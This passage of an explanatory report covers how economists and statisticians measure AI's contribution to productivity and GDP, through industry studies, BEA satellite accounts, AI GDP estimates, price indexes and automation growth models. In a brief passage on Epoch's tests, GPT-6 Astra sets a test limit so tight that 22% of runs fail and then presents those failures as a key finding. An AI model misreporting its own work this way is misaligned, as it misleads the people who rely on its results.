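The controls may also remove part of AI's effect. If a firm hired ICT specialists in order to use AI, their contribution is part of that effect, but the calculation attributes it to skills. And because national samples are limited, a positive effect may not be statistically significant. The OECD's figures do rule out attributing the whole 7.7% or 31% to AI.

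The measure of productivity that Calvino and colleagues use, turnover per employee, is also crude because it rises when a firm outsources work. Suppose the invented bank has 300 staff, including 30 programmers, and a turnover of €90 million. If it closes its software department and buys the same code from outside, turnover per employee rises from €300,000 to €333,000, although the bank is no more efficient. That 11% increase is larger than the entire French advantage. Firms that use AI may well buy more of their software from others.

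A newer survey gives a smaller but more reliable estimate of the gain. Aldasoro and colleagues, whose work the OECD cites, studied 12,000 firms in the 27 EU countries and estimated that adopting AI raises a firm's labour productivity by 4% in the short run.

### Where industry and firm results clash

In both industry and firm studies, AI users tend to be ahead in productivity, and their advantage shrinks when economists account for other differences. But estimates of how much AI adds differ. If another 10% of an industry's firms adopted AI and each became 4% more productive, the industry would see a one-time productivity gain of about 0.4%. The gain might be double that because large firms use AI more. The Kansas City Fed's comparison implies 2 percentage points of extra productivity growth every year for the same difference in adoption.

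Benefits that spread between firms could explain part of the discrepancy, for example if AI users supply cheaper services to others in their industry. Competition works in the opposite direction, because a clothing retailer that uses AI to win customers from a rival raises its own turnover per employee without the industry selling more clothes. Spillovers would have to be very large to turn 0.4% or 0.8% into 2 points a year, so most of the industry-level link probably reflects what AI-intensive industries were like before they had AI.

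Timing may explain part of the gap. The OECD's firm data end in 2023, before most firms were making serious use of generative AI, while the Kansas City and Dallas comparisons extend later. AI has improved greatly since 2023, so firms using it today could be gaining more than 4%.

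## Can AI be counted as a set of products instead?

Economists who compare AI-intensive industries with others have to label whole industries, even if AI plays a part in only some of what each one produces. They could instead count AI goods and services, whichever industry produces them. If a bank wrote its own fraud-detection model, the total would include the value of that model but not the bank's other output. A software company that sells only payroll programs would add nothing.

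BEA has used this approach for tourism, outdoor recreation and the digital economy. In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) work out what an AI version would require, beginning with simple transactions that show how AI enters American GDP today.

### How AI enters GDP today

Suppose a telecoms company pays a software developer $100 for a customer service program that uses AI. The developer spends $20 on rent, electricity and other inputs, so its value added is $80 and its suppliers' is $20. BEA records the program as $100 of software investment, which adds $100 to GDP.

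The telecoms company could also make the program itself with its existing resources, doing research worth $50 and then writing software worth $50. BEA counts both as investment, so GDP again rises by $100, but all the value added now belongs to the telecoms industry. A list of AI-producing industries would leave out this $100, just as a list of software firms left out the invented bank's in-house code.

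AI can also be an input. Suppose a developer pays $25 for three months' use of an AI coding tool and sells the software it writes for $100. BEA treats such a short licence as a purchased input, so the AI company's value added is $25, the developer's is $75, and GDP is $100. If the licence ran for more than a year, the $25 would count as investment, and GDP would be $125.

| Case | Added to GDP | Who gets the value added | How BEA records the AI |
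|---|---|---|---|
| Program bought from a developer | $100 | Developer $80, its suppliers $20 | Investment in software |
| Program built in-house | $100 | Telecoms company $100 | Investment, half in research and half in software |
| AI tool rented for three months | $100 | AI company $25, developer $75 | Purchased input, subtracted from the developer's output |

GDP includes the AI in every case, but the supply and use tables have no separate line for it. AI built into a physical product is at least as hard to find, because the price of a car with automatic braking covers both the software and the steel.

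Highfill and colleagues warn against treating the $25 licence as the value of the AI in the developer's software. The tool probably also made the developer's staff faster, and that gain ends up in the developer's operating surplus, where BEA cannot separate it from everything else that affects profits.

### What an AI satellite account would include

A satellite account for AI would follow the same steps as BEA's digital economy account, beginning with the choice of product categories. Highfill and colleagues compared definitions of AI from the Census Bureau, the US patent office, the OECD and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify suitable categories. They concluded that the account could cover chips, software, computer and data services, and research and development. Most suppliers would be in manufacturing, information, and professional and business services.

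The definition of AI still matters. The Census Bureau counts predictive analytics and data analytics as AI, so a satellite account that followed it might include sales-forecasting software that companies have used for years. Whether to count data centres is also unsettled. Highfill and colleagues accept that there is a case for including their construction. According to Arora, BEA's planned experimental statistics will include both construction and energy use.

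Estimating the AI share of each category is harder than choosing the categories, because every category also contains products that are not AI. The possible sources all have gaps:

| What BEA needs to measure | Possible source | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Trade statistics | They combine AI chips with other chips |
| AI chips | Annual reports of Nvidia and other chip companies | They may not separate American from foreign production, and the detail changes from year to year |
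| AI hardware, software and services | A commercial database of AI revenue | It may cost too much |
| AI software | Official data on jobs such as data scientist and database architect | These workers also do non-AI work |
| AI research | National Science Foundation surveys | They first asked about AI in 2019 and have not asked consistently since |
| Prices | Commercial data | No agency collects prices specifically for AI products |

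Chips may be the easiest to measure, because a few companies' annual reports could cover much of the market. In-house AI is probably the hardest. A telecoms company that writes its own customer service program has no sale to report, and the people who wrote it may have job titles that do not mention AI.

*Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026), by the same economists, restates the proposal and warns that new government surveys would take many years to produce usable data. BEA's experimental figures will therefore have to use existing sources. In late November 2026, BEA still listed the figures as a plan for the year. Its website now calls the subject the "SI economy", because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

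### An estimate of AI GDP

*Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), by Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute, and Patrick McKelvey, of the Bank of Canada, estimates the value of AI computing from the electricity that American AI data centres use. Each type of chip draws a known amount of power, so Korinek and McKelvey can convert electricity into hours of chip use and multiply the hours by the price of renting each type of chip. On this basis, computing for AI was worth $37 billion in 2023 and $219 billion in 2025.

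They assume that AI companies use half of this computing to train and develop models and half to run them for users (inference). Nobody publishes the actual split. They also assume that companies sell AI services for 1.5 times the cost of the computing used to provide them.

To turn these figures into a GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI data centres and laboratories are on an island. The island sells AI services to the rest of the economy and invests in new models. It imports electricity and human labour, which they subtract, as in any country's GDP. It also imports chips and buildings, but these count as investment too, so the two entries cancel out.

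| Part of AI GDP in 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and development | 109.6 |
| Sales of AI services | 164.4 |
| Data centre staff | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Staff who build and run AI services | −11.0 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

That is up from $42 billion in 2023, a growth rate of about 145% a year, and is about equal to the revenue of American scheduled airlines.

Neither assumption changes the estimate's order of magnitude. If companies used 70% of their computing for inference instead of half, AI GDP would be $268 billion, and at 30% it would be $233 billion. If they sold services for twice the cost of computing instead of 1.5 times, AI GDP would be about $305 billion. The rental prices matter more, because almost everything else in the calculation is proportional to them.

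The island's GDP is not a component of official GDP. BEA's accounts would include the pay of an AI company's engineers in the company's value added, but Korinek and McKelvey subtract it as an import from the human economy.

### Why the price index decides the result

Economists measure real growth by dividing spending by a price index, also called a deflator, because spending alone does not show the quantity of AI that customers get for their money.

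Suppose a company spends €1,000 on an AI service that costs €10 for every thousand questions it answers. The next year it spends €1,050, just 5% more. How much more AI it has bought depends entirely on what happened to the price of answers of the same quality:

| Fall in price | New price per thousand questions | Questions answered | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10.00 | 105,000 | 5% |
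| 25% | €7.50 | 140,000 | 40% |
| 94% | €0.60 | 1,750,000 | 1,650% |
| 97% | €0.30 | 3,500,000 | 3,400% |

When prices are falling this fast, small differences in the price index have large effects on the measured quantity. For the same spending, a price fall of 97% gives twice the quantity that a fall of 94% does.

Korinek and McKelvey had to choose between figures much like the last two. They took prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Other researchers had sorted the models there into tiers by scores on standard tests and recorded the lowest price in each tier every week. Korinek and McKelvey linked the monthly changes within tiers into one index. A new top tier enters the index the month after it appears, so its arrival does not distort the trend.

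The price of a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell by about 97% a year, so the same money bought about 35 times as much text as a year earlier. But the length of models' answers to the same test questions also grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives about 16 times as much useful output for the same money, a price fall of about 94% a year.

Actual spending rose about 2.4-fold a year, and 2.4 times 16 gives growth in AI services of nearly 39-fold a year. Korinek and McKelvey use a different index for training, which gives slower growth of about ninefold a year. That index is based on research showing that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two-thirds a year. Combining the parts, they find that real AI GDP grew by about 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025.

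Official price indexes rarely fall nearly as fast. Korinek and McKelvey describe falls of 20% to 30% a year as outliers even in fast-moving industries such as semiconductors. If they had applied a 25% fall to all of AI GDP in 2025, their estimate of real growth would have been about 225%.

Using the wrong prices could even make AI output appear to grow more slowly than spending. Demand for AI has made chips and servers more expensive, according to estimates that Highfill and colleagues cite, and Carollo and colleagues report rising prices for memory chips. A statistical agency would make this error if it had no prices for AI services and used hardware prices instead.

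### Objections to the price index

The most serious doubt is whether a test score measures anything buyers value. A company that uses AI to tidy up emails gains little from a model that is better at advanced mathematics but no better at writing. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this, and add that customers often use a more powerful model than a task requires, or use AI where it hardly helps. They answer that the index measures AI's productive capacity, not its value to people. They also think real growth would be extraordinary even if the index somewhat overstated the improvement.

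A smaller price fall would change the size of the result but not its direction. If the true fall were 75% a year, the same money would buy four times as much each year instead of 16 times, and real growth in AI services would be about 870% instead of more than 3,700%. Both growth rates are extraordinary, but choosing one over the other would substantially change a productivity calculation.

The paper's estimates of the level of AI GDP are harder to defend than its growth rates. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, close to the size of the American economy. Customers bought that much AI only because its price had fallen, and many of the extra uses were probably worth little more than the lower price.

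Korinek and McKelvey also combine spending estimated from computing costs with the prices customers pay. This works only if AI companies' profit margins stay about the same. If the companies cut their margins to win customers, prices would fall faster than costs, and the calculation would overstate real output. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that margins are positive but modest, and they consider a stable margin plausible, though they acknowledge having little information about it.

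Most AI services are also inputs to other products, and GDP counts only the final product. A 16-fold increase in the output of an AI coding tool adds to real GDP only if developers produce more or better software. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality improvement passed through to final products, American growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They present this as an upper limit, which is sensible because a 4-point boost would mean official statisticians had missed more than half of the economy's true growth.

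Evidence from earlier technologies supports both sides. Official figures understated how fast semiconductor prices fell, and the American consumer price index for telecoms rose 2.3 points a year too fast because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones. But economists who studied the productivity slowdown of the 2000s and 2010s concluded that such errors were too small to explain it. Korinek and McKelvey accept this and do not claim that errors in measuring AI materially affect GDP today. They expect the errors to matter more if AI begins to replace human labour instead of assisting it.

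Korinek and McKelvey's method has one clear advantage over counting revenue, which is that it includes free services. Many people use AI without paying, and a measure that adds up sales would record nothing for them. Korinek and McKelvey instead count the computing that free users consume. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), they call on statistical agencies to start building AI satellite accounts now.

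### AI in the 2025 System of National Accounts

The 2025 System of National Accounts, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in March 2025, is the first edition to name AI as an asset. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) summarises the guidance behind the change. That guidance defines AI as a computer program that runs a system "capable of recognition, reasoning, communication, and prediction" in a way that emulates humans. Read literally, this requires all four abilities. A bank's model that only predicts which loans will go bad might not qualify, although the Census Bureau would count it as AI.

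The drafters considered treating AI as a machine but chose software. A discussion note from the UN Statistics Division treats a self-driving car as a car that contains an AI system, because its main purpose is to move people and goods rather than to reason.

The guidance also specifies what counts toward an AI system's value. Suppose an AI company spends €100 million developing a model, including €30 million on preparing training data, and then pays €5 million a year for a live news feed. The accounts would record €70 million as investment in AI, €30 million as investment in data, and the news feed as a purchased input. Data counts as an asset only if its owner uses it in production for more than a year, according to IMF slides. American statisticians are already preparing for the change in how data is treated. BEA's *Research Spotlights* reports that two 2026 papers develop experimental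 estimates of the data that firms produce for their own use.

Statisticians will usually value AI that a company builds for itself by adding up the costs of building it and adding a mark-up to approximate the market price. Fonteneau and colleagues expect this to give conservative figures. If the company's €70 million model turned out to be worth €500 million, the accounts would still record an investment of about €70 million plus the mark-up. Later sales of the model's services would count in GDP as they occurred.

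The new accounts encourage countries to report AI separately, but countries may struggle to do so. The UN Statistics Division's record of the discussions includes concerns about whether statisticians could compile separate figures for software, AI and data. The guidance recommends including categories for AI systems in the next international classification of products. Such categories could eventually help most, because BEA's main difficulty is that AI has no product category of its own.

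### The OECD's estimate of AI investment

Fonteneau and colleagues, most of them at the OECD, did not wait for the new accounts. They take ordinary spending figures from official statistics and multiply each by an estimate of the share that relates to AI:

AI investment = Σₖ spendingₖ × AI shareₖ

Here k is a type of spending, such as computer hardware. If a country invests €20 billion in software and the AI share is 6%, its AI investment in software is €1.2 billion. The shares come from patents, university courses and workforce data. Each type of spending has one share, except research and development, which uses the average of two.

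The estimate for the 27 EU countries in 2023 is €257 billion, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. Private investors account for about 73% of the total.

| Type of investment | Share of total | € billion |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, such as the pay of ICT specialists who work on AI, university teaching and staff training | 41% | 105 |
| Data, software and equipment | 37% | 95 |
| Research and development | 13% | 33 |
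| Organisation, brands and design | 9% | 23 |

The total is much broader than investment in the national accounts, which count the software a programmer writes as investment but do not count the programmer's salary separately. Fonteneau and colleagues include both the pay of AI specialists and spending on software, so they may count some work twice. In the invented bank, for example, the programmers' pay would appear under skills, and the €10 million of software they write would appear under data, software and equipment.

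The shares are rough substitutes for data that nobody collects. The share of patents that mention AI can show what inventors are working on, but companies may spend a very different share of their equipment budgets on AI.

Other estimates suggest that the uncertainty is wider than the published range. The European Commission's AI Watch project put EU investment in AI at €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020, up 20% to 28% in a year. Even if the higher figure had grown 28% a year until 2023, it would have reached €34 billion, about an eighth of the OECD's total.

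Korinek and McKelvey put American AI GDP at $42 billion in 2023, and the OECD estimated EU investment in AI at €257 billion that year. The two estimates measure different things, and Europe's AI sector was not six times as large as America's. The OECD counts much of the spending that goes into using AI, including pay, training and reorganisation, while Korinek and McKelvey count the output of data centres and subtract pay. By the OECD's method, the United States invested €90 billion in AI research alone in 2023, nearly three times as much as the EU.

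### How imports shrink the domestic footprint

A country can spend a great deal on AI products without making many of them. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports, because those were produced abroad.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the American economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumes that companies imported about 90% of the extra computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction.

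Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre: $70 on computers, $10 on communications equipment and $20 on construction. With Furman's import shares, $73 goes to foreign producers and $27 to American ones. Investment rises by $100 and imports by $73, so GDP rises by $27. For the boom as a whole, he assumes an import share of 75%, so domestic production accounts for about a third of a percentage point of GDP, out of the original 1.3 points.

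To include the knock-on effects, Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. Construction workers spend their wages, which adds to demand, but the Fed also raises interest rates, which reduces other investment such as housing. He estimated that the boom has raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices roughly doubles the effect to 0.6%, because shareholders spend more as their wealth grows.

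Furman calls this the result of just one model. In *What If?*, which sets out the full simulations, he cautions that the Fed's model tends to show small effects, partly because it captures offsetting forces and partly because economists estimated it from calmer periods. On the other hand, trade data suggest that the import share could be higher than 75%, which would make the effect smaller.

Quarterly figures suggest the same. The economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors in the third quarter of 2026. Because imports are subtracted in calculating GDP, the two roughly cancelled out in their contributions to growth. The comparison leaves out data centre construction, which is mostly domestic.

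Imports reduce AI's share of GDP mainly in the year when companies buy the equipment. Once a foreign-made chip is running in the United States, the computing it provides counts as American output. Korinek and McKelvey's figure therefore includes the rental value of imported chips, and it can keep growing even if the country makes no chips. For governments, spending is the best guide to demand for electricity and equipment, while domestic value added measures the income the industry generates at home.

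### What the count leaves out

Counting AI products measures the output of the companies that make AI, while the OECD's productivity forecasts concern the industries that use it. Carollo and colleagues find that AI companies have grown extremely fast while AI's effect on American productivity still appears small. AI could also raise productivity a lot while AI companies grow slowly.

Suppose the invented bank pays €1 million a year for an AI service and saves €3 million on outside lawyers and translators. Its value added rises by €2 million. An AI satellite account would include the AI company's sales but none of the bank's gain, which would still be counted under finance.

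If the price of the service then fell by 94% and the bank kept using the same amount, its bill would drop to €60,000 and its value added would rise by another €940,000. AI's measured share of GDP would shrink, although the bank was making more money from the same amount of AI. Adjusting for prices would remove the apparent fall but still show no growth, because the quantity of AI had not changed.

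Product categories for AI would nevertheless help economists identify AI-dependent industries. A line for AI services in the use table would show how much banks, hospitals and clothing retailers spend on them. Economists could then rank industries by these purchases instead of by patents or job adverts. This ranking would still miss AI that firms build for themselves, along with free and bundled tools.

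Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, propose filling some of these gaps by combining official surveys with AI companies' records of customer use, by sector and region. Such records could show that one industry uses ten times as much AI as another, but not how much more it produces as a result.

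## Does the method still work if AI can do most kinds of work?

Economists who sort industries by AI intensity assume that AI helps some industries much more than others. Forecasts based on exposure and adoption also work best if the gains are modest. Both conditions become less likely to hold as AI improves.

### Scores that go out of date

An exposure score reflects what AI could do when the score was assigned. The OECD's forecasts use ratings based on the language models of 2023, and its newer occupational measure uses ratings from November 2024. For the newer ratings, the OECD placed AI on nine five-level scales, where level 5 means that AI can simulate every aspect of the human ability. Experts used their judgement for abilities such as social interaction and creativity because few formal tests of them exist. The OECD planned regular revisions, starting in early 2026.

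Old scores can rank industries in the wrong order as well as understate their exposure. On the newer measure, the average gap between AI's abilities and the jobs was 3.3 at the invented law firm and 2.5 at the restaurant. Suppose AI gains two levels in total on abilities that lawyers need and cooks don't. The lawyers' gap falls from 5.8 to 3.8 and the firm's average falls to 2.3, so AI's abilities are now closer to the law firm's jobs than to the restaurant's.

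AI has changed a great deal since 2024. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Good test results do not mean AI can do a whole job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models some of its staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results as it would an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but someone would have had to correct or reject the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such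 a tight limit on the models it was testing that 22% of runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Again, none met the employee standard.

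These failures do not prove that exposure scores are too high, because a task counts as exposed if AI at least halves the time a person needs for it. If an analyst takes four hours to write a report but only an hour and a half to check and correct an AI draft, the task is exposed even though the draft fails Epoch's test.

Epoch's results are more informative about the task-level gain. Having to check every draft limits how much time AI can save, but most of the checking time disappears once the drafts are reliable. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. The 30% gain in the OECD's forecasts, which comes from experiments that ended by 2023, can therefore go out of date just as exposure scores do.

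Experts could update the scores more often, but doing so is getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, find that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### When every industry passes the threshold

Even with up-to-date scores, the label "AI-intensive" may stop being useful. The table shows the share of work that firms do with AI in eight hypothetical industries of equal size.

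| Industry | Today | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 95% |
| Banking | 40% | 90% |
| Media | 30% | 85% |
| Retail | 15% | 80% |
| Health care | 10% | 70% |
| Car making | 10% | 65% |
| Construction | 5% | 40% |
| Farming | 5% | 35% |

If an economist calls an industry AI-intensive when AI is involved in at least 25% of its work, three of the eight industries qualify today and all eight qualify later. The AI-intensive share of the economy rises from 37.5% to 100%, the outcome IMF staff warned about for the digital economy, and no other industries remain for comparison.

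An economist who labels the top quarter instead will always pick two industries, here software and banking. That leaves the other six as a comparison group, but the comparison can mislead. Suppose AI raises productivity by 30% on the work it is involved in. Today, software and banking gain 13.5% on average and the other six industries gain 3.8%. Later, the gains are 27.8% and 18.8%. The gap between the two groups shrinks slightly, from 9.8 to 9.0 points, even though the average gain across all eight industries rises from 6.2% to 21%.

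BEA's economists compared AI-intensive industries with others, using an equation with a term for whatever affects all industries in a given year. If they repeated the comparison in an economy where AI could do most kinds of work, that term would absorb the part of AI's effect that industries share. The estimated effect could then be close to zero even if AI were raising productivity in every industry.

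Earlier automation has made some thresholds useless. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950. In recent years, the share in the sectors they studied ranged from about 50% in retail to over 85% in computers and electronics. A 40% threshold would have excluded American business as a whole in 1950, but every sector they studied now passes it.

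The meaning of a top-quarter label also changes over time. In BEA's 2022 ranking, a sector could count as AI-intensive with about 7% of its firms using AI. If use spreads, a sector where 60% of firms use AI might fall outside the top quarter.

Economists can avoid both problems by using each industry's figure directly instead of sorting industries into groups. The OECD's forecasts already work this way. But the share of firms that use AI will also stop being informative as it approaches 100%, and statisticians would then need to measure how much firms use AI, for example in spending or hours.

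### Why large gains break the multiplication

The productivity forecasts rely on Hulten's theorem and multiply the gain on some tasks by those tasks' share of GDP before the gain. The result is accurate for a small gain, which barely changes the share, but a large gain can change it a lot because the tasks become much cheaper and people may spend a smaller or larger part of their income on them.

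In a simple model where workers and equipment can move between tasks, the exact answer is:

GDP after ÷ GDP before = [(1 − s) + s × A^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here s is the tasks' initial share of GDP, A is the factor by which AI multiplies their productivity, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between these tasks and other work. In the next table, AI helps with a third of the economy and σ is 0.5. The last column is for a version of the model where everyone stays in their old tasks.

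| Productivity gain on the tasks | Share × gain | Exact, workers move | Exact, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 10% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 33% | 23% | 20% |
| 900% | 300% | 68% | 43% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 125% | 50% |

The multiplication is nearly right in the first two rows and far too high in the last two. It can also be too low. With an elasticity of 3, doubling productivity on these tasks would raise GDP by 41%, rather than the 33% the multiplication gives, because people would switch heavily to whatever AI had made cheap.

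The gains in the OECD's forecasts are mostly small enough for the multiplication to be a reasonable approximation. The largest industry gains are 15–20% over ten years, and for a 20% gain the exact answer in this example is 6.1%, against 6.7% from the multiplication. The OECD's model also allows for spending to shift towards industries that improve slowly. Problems would arise if an economist used the multiplication with much larger gains.

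Economists studying past growth can keep the weights accurate by updating them every year. Forecasters have to predict how the weights will change, which requires choosing an elasticity. The history of computers suggests a low one. Jones and Tonetti note that the share of American business income that goes to owners of information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. They use an elasticity of 0.3.

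### The tasks that hold growth back

When the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential, and total output depends most on the tasks that improve least, which economists call weak links. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Charles Jones's example that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is far less than 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer.

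Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed. Software is about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited productivity in software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and by less if it is 0.3. If AI did all cognitive tasks, which they estimate are a third of GDP, the gain would be 18% at an elasticity of 0.3.

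The 18% figure depends heavily on two assumptions. At an elasticity of 0.75, GDP would be 3.4 times as large. Jones and Tonetti have decent reasons to assume a low elasticity, since most studies find that capital and labour replace each other only to a limited degree. But those studies cover machines that could do far fewer tasks than AI can.

The other assumption is that people who used to do cognitive work add nothing elsewhere. If all of them, and the equipment they used, moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as everyone else, GDP would rise by almost 80%, even at an elasticity of 0.3. Many would need retraining, so the actual gain is probably somewhere in between. A list of AI-dependent industries cannot settle this, because the gain depends on what workers do after they leave those industries.

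### Faster research

An industry list shows how much AI companies sell or add to GDP, but not how fast their products improve, which affects exposure and task-level gains in every other industry. Suppose a third of tasks are exposed today and the share rises by 3 percentage points a year, to 63% after ten years. If AI improves twice as fast and the share rises by 6 points a year, it reaches 93%. Compared with a forecast that kept exposure at a third, the OECD's formula would give a gain 1.9 times as large in the first case and 2.8 times as large in the second.

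AI progress seems to have sped up about that much in at least one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI.

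The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the rest. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best in Epoch's tests.

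Researchers must have sped up far more than overall progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms, and researchers improve only the algorithms, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing count equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the current speed-up in labour at perhaps ten times, with great uncertainty. Anthropic employees' informal estimates average about 12 times.

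A tenfold speed-up in labour that only doubles progress suggests that weak links limit progress, but only mildly. Economists who expect much stronger limits find the doubling harder to explain. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling rules out the strictest version of the view that scarce computing power holds research back, but that a shortage could still slow progress later. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far.

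OpenAI has published figures on its own coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main ones:

| Research tasks | Agents' estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
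| Monitoring training runs | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25%, August to October |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not reflect ability alone. In September it had warned in *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress would probably lag behind such figures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

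The industry methods would miss most of this. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, but a company's use of its own product isn't a sale. Statisticians would usually value the resulting research at its cost, no matter how much AI sped it up.

### Forecasts that model automation directly

Some economists model which tasks machines take over instead of using industry lists. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment in chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks and lets companies run more copies of AI on the tasks it already does. Output rises, and investors put part of the increase back into AI.

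Users of GATE choose settings such as how much effective compute full automation requires and how easily AI's work can replace human work. They can also choose whether workers who lose tasks to AI move to the remaining ones or leave the labour force, which is also the difference between the 18% and 80% figures above. GATE therefore lets users compare scenarios but doesn't produce a single growth forecast.

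Epoch's model has no industries. It represents work as one fixed set of tasks and does not distinguish manual from cognitive work, so an accountant's tasks are as hard to automate as a plumber's unless they require different amounts of computing. It also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI. A planner makes all the investment decisions to get the best outcome for consumers over time, although users can make this planner undervalue research.

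Jones and Tonetti instead start from the past, estimating that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people on individual tasks. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87% of their TFP growth since then would not have happened.

One input to that estimate is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each sector's tasks and judge which ones machines did in each decade. If automation actually happened half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

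Their simulations let automation speed up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, economic growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. In both simulations, growth speeds up slowly at first because the tasks that people still do limit output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones likewise concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

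The results are preliminary and have already changed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites figures from an earlier version of the paper, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The forecast also still depends on a choice of industries, because Jones and Tonetti get slow growth if they assume that AI will make the economy resemble all of American business and an explosion if they assume it will resemble only the country's computer makers.

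### Why industry detail still matters

Even if AI can do most kinds of work, it will not necessarily do them in every industry. Industries will still differ in regulation and in how ready their firms are for AI, and physical work is another obstacle. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Construction, education and care therefore have more weak links than software does.

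Past automation was also uneven. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over less than 1% of the remaining human tasks each year in retail, where automation was slowest, and more than 4% in software and computers, where it was fastest.

Price may also preserve differences in how much industries use AI. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and will become more so, since many tasks already don't justify paying for Fable 5.2. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers areas such as chip design, finance and law, where they expect the best models to matter most. That is sensible for tracking the best models but gives little information about the excluded industries. The price of a given level of performance has also been falling fast, so next year's ordinary models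 may be worth using for tasks that don't justify paying for today's best model.

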